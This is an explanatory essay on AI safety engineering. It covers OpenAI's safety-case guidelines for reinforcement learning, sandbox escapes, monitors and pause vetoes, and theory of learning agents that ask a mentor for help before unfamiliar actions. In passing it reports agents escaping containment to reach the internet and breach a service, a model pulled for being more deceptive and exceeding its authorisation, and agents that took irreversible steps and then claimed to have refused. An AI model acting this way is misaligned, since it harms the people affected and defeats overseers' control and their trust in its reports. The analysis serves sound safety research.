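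Detection is harder to test in this way. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time, even with a delay like September's. But OpenAI designed the new system after studying that attack, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch other attacks.

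### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. In late September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for writing one before a frontier model undergoes reinforcement learning, the stage at which rewards shape its behaviour.

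The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes requirements for training models to stay within bounds, containing them and monitoring them. In training, developers should review the tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them. They should also measure how often models recognise tests, and block a run if this happens too often. To contain models, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service that a model can reach. To monitor them, developers should keep records that agents can't alter and have a system that can alert staff and pause a run.

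The guidelines also make managers responsible. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September, when a person acknowledged the alert within minutes and the run continued anyway. Having several managers with vetoes may add less protection than it appears to, because they all read the same safety case and the same false assumption could mislead them all.

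Neither account mentions a limit on the probability of catastrophe, per run or in total. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A numerical threshold for recognising tests would limit one warning sign rather than the risk of catastrophe.

Bounding the total risk would require estimates of the number of escapes, the chance that staff or software fail to stop each one in time, and the chance that an unstopped escape ends in catastrophe. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts the September incident as the second escape in three months. At that pace there would be eight a year, and keeping the yearly risk below 1% would require fewer than 1 escape in 800 to end in catastrophe. By the rule of three, showing this would take 2,400 escapes without a catastrophe.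 The pace is also uncertain, since two events are consistent with anywhere from one to 29 a year. The count of two itself depends on what qualifies as an escape, because OpenAI's report mentions agents that reached the internet in May.

The claim would also need a separate allowance for failures that many runs share. An assessor can't treat 10,000 runs of one model as 10,000 independent trials. Evidence from the previous model may not carry over either. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The assessor therefore can't assume that the risk falls with each release.

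The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not use after release, when most runs happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on sandboxes during training because it can't yet fully trust its models' behaviour. After release, models get wider access, and their training and the controls around them matter more. Enforced barriers are therefore weaker than in the laboratory, and safety depends more on the model's compliance, once millions of people use it. OpenAI reviews safety at each stage, but a low risk in training would not by itself limit the total risk.

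### Engineering without knowing the agent

In November 2026 a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that safety engineering assumes knowledge about agents that nobody has. An engineer can list the ways a pump may fail and look up how often each has happened. The objection is strong because a capable agent, unlike a pump, might search for a way to cause failure that isn't on the list. OpenAI advises defenders to assume that models can discover unknown flaws and attack the systems that control those models. An agent skilled enough to beat one barrier is also more likely to beat the next, so even barriers with nothing else in common may fail together.

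The September safety case illustrates the problem. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, the run continued for hours afterwards. Thezvi raises a related worry that a safety case that works through a list of risks may leave out the dangerous one.

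These methods can still be useful when they can't produce a trustworthy number. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could tell which one had failed. A developer can also measure how often a stop switch works, or cut a network cable, without a theory of the agent's goals. Thezvi doubts that the guidelines would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks that following them fully would be far better than current practice. The objection is therefore strongest against claims such as "the total risk is below 1%", and is a poor reason not to test a stop switch.

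Another response is to avoid building agents that nobody can understand well enough to assess. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be raised only as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity could help companies agree on which models are most capable, but it does not measure how often a monitor misses an attack. Someone would still have to decide what miss rate is low enough to count as reliable monitoring, and test for it with attacks that do not all come from copies of the same model.

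## Learning agents that ask for help before unfamiliar actions

Nobody can list every way a capable agent might cause a disaster and write a rule against each. An agent could instead notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask a person what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent can come to act almost entirely alone while its total risk of catastrophe stays close to that of the person it asks. This is probably the closest theory has come to bounding a learning agent's total risk. The person must be safe, though, and the agent must recognise and ask about every unfamiliar situation it meets.

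### Multiplying the chances of survival

Most learning algorithms try every action and keep what works, which is a bad way for a surgical robot to find out which cuts are fatal. In the model of Plaut and his co-authors, the agent faces T rounds. In each round it sees a situation, x, and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The *payoff* of an action, written μ, is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product

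chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's *shortfall* (learning theorists call it regret) is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. If the mentor would have a 99.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 98.5% chance, the shortfall is one percentage point.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To reuse an answer, it needs an assumption called *local generalisation*. If x′ is another situation, then

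|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

The first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls towards zero as T grows, its worst-case shortfall approaches 1. So in some worlds the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does. This holds even if the situations arrive at random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

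To prove it, Plaut and colleagues construct a world in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1 and two actions are possible. They divide the range into equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. An answer in one section therefore doesn't help the agent in the others, and it can only guess in sections where it has never asked. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalisation allows.

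Suppose that L is 1, there are a million rounds, and the world has twice as many sections as the agent asks questions:

| Share of rounds in which the agent asks | Sections | Average risk of a wrong action | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 200,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 | over 99.99% |

In every row the agent learns the safe action in half the sections and guesses in the rest, so it takes about 250,000 wrong actions. If there were ten times as many rounds and the agent asked for help in the same share of them, there could be ten times as many sections. The agent would then take ten times as many wrong actions, each a tenth as dangerous, and the total risk would be the same. The total risk depends only on the share of rounds in which the agent asks, and it rises to 100% as that share falls to zero.

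### When the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn

The coin-toss world is hopeless because the mentor's behaviour there can be arbitrarily complicated. The second theorem assumes that the mentor follows one policy from a class that the agent knows in advance, and that the class is limited in one of two ways.

One limit is on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of actions is matched by some policy in the class. It is two for policies of the form "intervene if the reading lies between two thresholds", because with three readings no such policy intervenes on the outer two but not the middle one. In the coin-toss world the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it has no limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are random enough that no set of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it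 would be if all situations were equally likely.

If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the policy class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner even if the learner hears the right answer after every round. This is a stricter condition than a finite VC dimension. For example, policies that "intervene above some threshold" have a VC dimension of one but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always choose another reading in the gap where the threshold might lie.

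The algorithm has two parts. In the first, the agent gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. In some rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and uses it to propose an action.

In the second part, the agent checks the proposed action against its stored answers by finding the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is further than a set distance, r, from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. The agent therefore asks even in a familiar situation if the mentor has not taken the proposed action in a similar one.

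The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the cost of each. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in a situation no more than r away, so the added risk is at most L × r, and

total shortfall ≤ number of mistakes × L × r

If a single number describes each situation, the algorithm sets r in proportion to T^(−2/3), and the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/3). The total shortfall therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would make 100 mistakes over a million rounds, each adding 1 in 10,000 to the shortfall, for a total of 1%, and it would ask for help in 10% of rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the shortfall would be 0.01%, and the agent would ask in 1% of rounds.

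Plaut and his co-authors also give an algorithm whose bound has no hidden constants. It works when the situations lie on a line and the mentor's action changes only a limited number of times along it. The agent divides the line into short stretches, asks once in each and reuses the answer. When it has used a stretch often enough, it splits the stretch in two and asks again in any half without an answer of its own. If the line has length 1, L is 1 and the mentor's action changes at most nine times, these numbers of questions keep the shortfall below 1%:

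| Rounds | Questions | Share of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 224,000 | 22% |
| 100 million | 2.2 million | 2.2% |
| 10 billion | 22 million | 0.22% |

By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 million failure-free tests to support a similar claim about a million uses. The agent needs far fewer answers from the mentor because the theorem relies on strong assumptions about the world. The agent can run the algorithm without knowing L, but the designer must know L to promise the 1% bound. If L is actually 100, the number of questions in the table gives no guarantee.

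### Total shortfall and average shortfall

Learning theorists usually require only that the average shortfall per round go to zero. That is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't protect against catastrophe. Suppose one agent adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1% per round over 10,000 rounds, and a better one adds 0.1% per round over a million. The second agent's average risk is ten times lower, but its cumulative hazard is 1,000 compared with the first agent's 100, and both are practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

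Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total shortfall to vanish as T, the planned length of the run, grows. Risk already taken never goes away, so the total cannot shrink during a run. But it can be smaller for longer planned runs, because an agent with a longer run ahead uses a smaller r from the start and asks more questions in all, although in a smaller share of its rounds.

### Actions that change what comes next

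In this first model, the mentor is judged on the situations the agent meets. Real actions also affect which situations come next, and some can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them can't tell which is which before its single attempt.

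They prove that in such environments, an agent with a mentor can earn an average reward per round that approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. This holds even if the agent never sees the same situation twice and is never reset. They compare the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap, the comparison also counts the reward it loses in every later round.

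The proof shows that the agent's total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the shortfall used to measure catastrophe. If the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the mentor's path, it can expect to lose at most about 1% of the reward from the whole run. So when the total shortfall for catastrophe approaches zero, the bound guarantees only that the average loss of reward per step does too. A guarantee about average reward alone would be weak protection, because a disaster in the last hundredth of a run reduces the reward by at most a hundredth. But the same algorithm also keeps the total shortfall for catastrophe small.

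The agent needs to know T in advance, but Plaut and colleagues note that a standard trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for some number of rounds, then for twice as many, and so on. When one number describes each situation, the limit on the shortfall falls by about a sixth with each doubling, apart from a logarithmic factor. The limits for all the stages therefore add up to a finite total, as a ceiling over unlimited time requires.

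The agent needs many more rounds when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With one number, cutting the limit on the shortfall tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. With ten numbers, it takes about 10^22 times as many, because the agent has to ask about examples spread through a ten-dimensional space. An agent that works with emails and computer files would need far more than ten numbers. Plaut and his co-authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that recorded examples could replace many of the questions.

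### An agent that assumes the worst

An earlier proposal, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), does not use a measure of similarity. Its agent starts with a large set of *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects just enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

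At each step the agent also picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The agent lets the mentor act if this estimate is sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case, or if every plan of the agent's own has a worst case of zero reward.

The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, such as a particular catastrophe, provided that a computer could recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. Consider a world-model that matches the real world exactly except that all reward stops for ever once the event happens. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and the agent sees causing the event as worthless. Let w be the probability that the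 agent gave this model at the outset. Then

chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/w

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't grow with use. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent, or even know what it is. But w may be tiny. If w is one in 100,000, keeping the chance of catastrophe below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. An agent that cautious might let the mentor act for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of it doing so eventually goes to zero, but not how soon.

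| | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of an action | Distance from situations where the mentor took it | Worst case among the likeliest world-models |
| Knowledge needed at the start | A class of policies that includes the mentor's | Sets of models that include the true world and the mentor |
| Limit on catastrophe | The mentor's risk plus a shortfall that vanishes as T grows | (1 − β)/w, excluding what the mentor causes |
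| Questions | Grow at a known rate, more slowly than T | Become rare, at an unknown rate |
| Computation | Expensive | Impractical unless the set of models is very simple |

### A mentor who is safe and available

Neither guarantee covers catastrophes that the mentor causes. If the mentor's small risks add up to a high total, an agent with no shortfall relative to the mentor is no safer. Plaut and his co-authors argue that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

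Human mentors also make slips, which the theory leaves out because it assumes the mentor follows a fixed policy. If a mentor slipped once in 10,000 answers, which is about the lowest rate nuclear assessors accept for a single human action, 100,000 questions would produce about ten wrong answers. The agent would store each wrong answer as an example and might repeat it in every similar situation, so a single slip could become a common-mode failure.

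There may also be too few mentors. If a company runs an agent 10,000 times a day with 200 tool calls per run, and 1% of the calls prompt a question, people must answer 20,000 questions a day. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 42 people, who would be answering quickly and repetitively. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, accept that mentors may be impractical on this scale and instead let the agent do nothing when it would have asked. They show that an agent which acts on its first input without checking how unfamiliar it is can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that if every input is far from familiar, a cautious agent has no safe way to learn and can only keep doing nothing. Their model assumes that doing nothing is always safe, but Waymo's stopped taxis showed that this is not true on a city street.

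Another option is to use an AI system as the mentor. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) had a small game-playing agent consult a language model whenever the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold. They measured uncertainty by running the agent's network repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. In FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling through holes, consulting the model did not improve performance on familiar tasks, but the combined system earned a reward of 0.95 on transfer tasks. Although that is a good score in a game, it does not support treating a language model as a mentor that almost never fails.

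### Telling similar situations apart

Without local generalisation, the positive theorem fails even for very simple mentors. Suppose an agent faces a million random situations, each equally likely to fall in any of 10,000 sections. The mentor takes the usual action in every section except one, where that action is fatal. In all the other sections, any action except the usual one is fatal. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has at most a 10% chance of finding the exceptional section, but it can expect about 100 of the situations to fall there.

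Real situations can resemble this one. The commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a single word but have very different consequences. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection, that the risk of cancer might jump once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a good description would then place spots just above and below that size far apart. The agent needs to know only the distance to its nearest stored example, not the description itself.

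That answer makes the assumption coherent but leaves open how to obtain the distances, which is the hard part. Plaut and his co-authors acknowledge that the algorithm needs what amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one remains a major open problem. A detector that works on ordinary cases could still miss the rare ones that matter, and the rule of three again limits what testing can show about those.

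### Whether the agent asks

The theorems assume that the agent always asks for help when its test requires it. A language model instructed to ask when unsure may sometimes fail to do so. If it should ask 100,000 times but skips 1 in 1,000 of those questions, it takes 100 unfamiliar actions without help. To keep the total risk from these actions below 1%, each would need a risk below about 1 in 10,000. The theorems don't guarantee that limit, because no stored example is close to these actions.

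Current models are poor at judging when to abstain from acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 of them with a score that penalises both acting when they should abstain and refusing when they should act. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused. Newer models may do better, but the ability to abstain was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so greater skill alone is no reason to expect improvement.

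Agents sometimes fail to act on risks they can recognise. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models which correctly call a command dangerous when asked will often carry it out as agents. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of models moving through simple grid worlds described in text, and found that the models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. A detector that reads a model's internal state might therefore recognise an unfamiliar situation in which the model would go ahead without asking. These results also fit the experiments in which agents wrote a rule down and then broke it.

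*Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that a supervisor usually can't see when an agent decides to proceed without asking for help. A day with few questions may therefore mean that the work was familiar or that the agent had stopped asking about unfamiliar actions. To find out which, someone would have to check a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking.

If the agent itself decides whether to ask, the guarantee depends on a compliance safeguard. A developer can make it an enforced barrier by having a separate program run the test and block any unfamiliar action until the mentor has answered. Tang and colleagues built a similar system. One component rewrites the run as an abstract description, which makes risks easier for models to spot, and a second model then reviews each proposed action. The full system cut risky actions by 55.3%, so nearly half remained. A program that only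 measured distances would be easier to test than a model that judges risk, but it would still need a reliable measure of distance, and the agent would have to be unable to alter the program or the stored answers.
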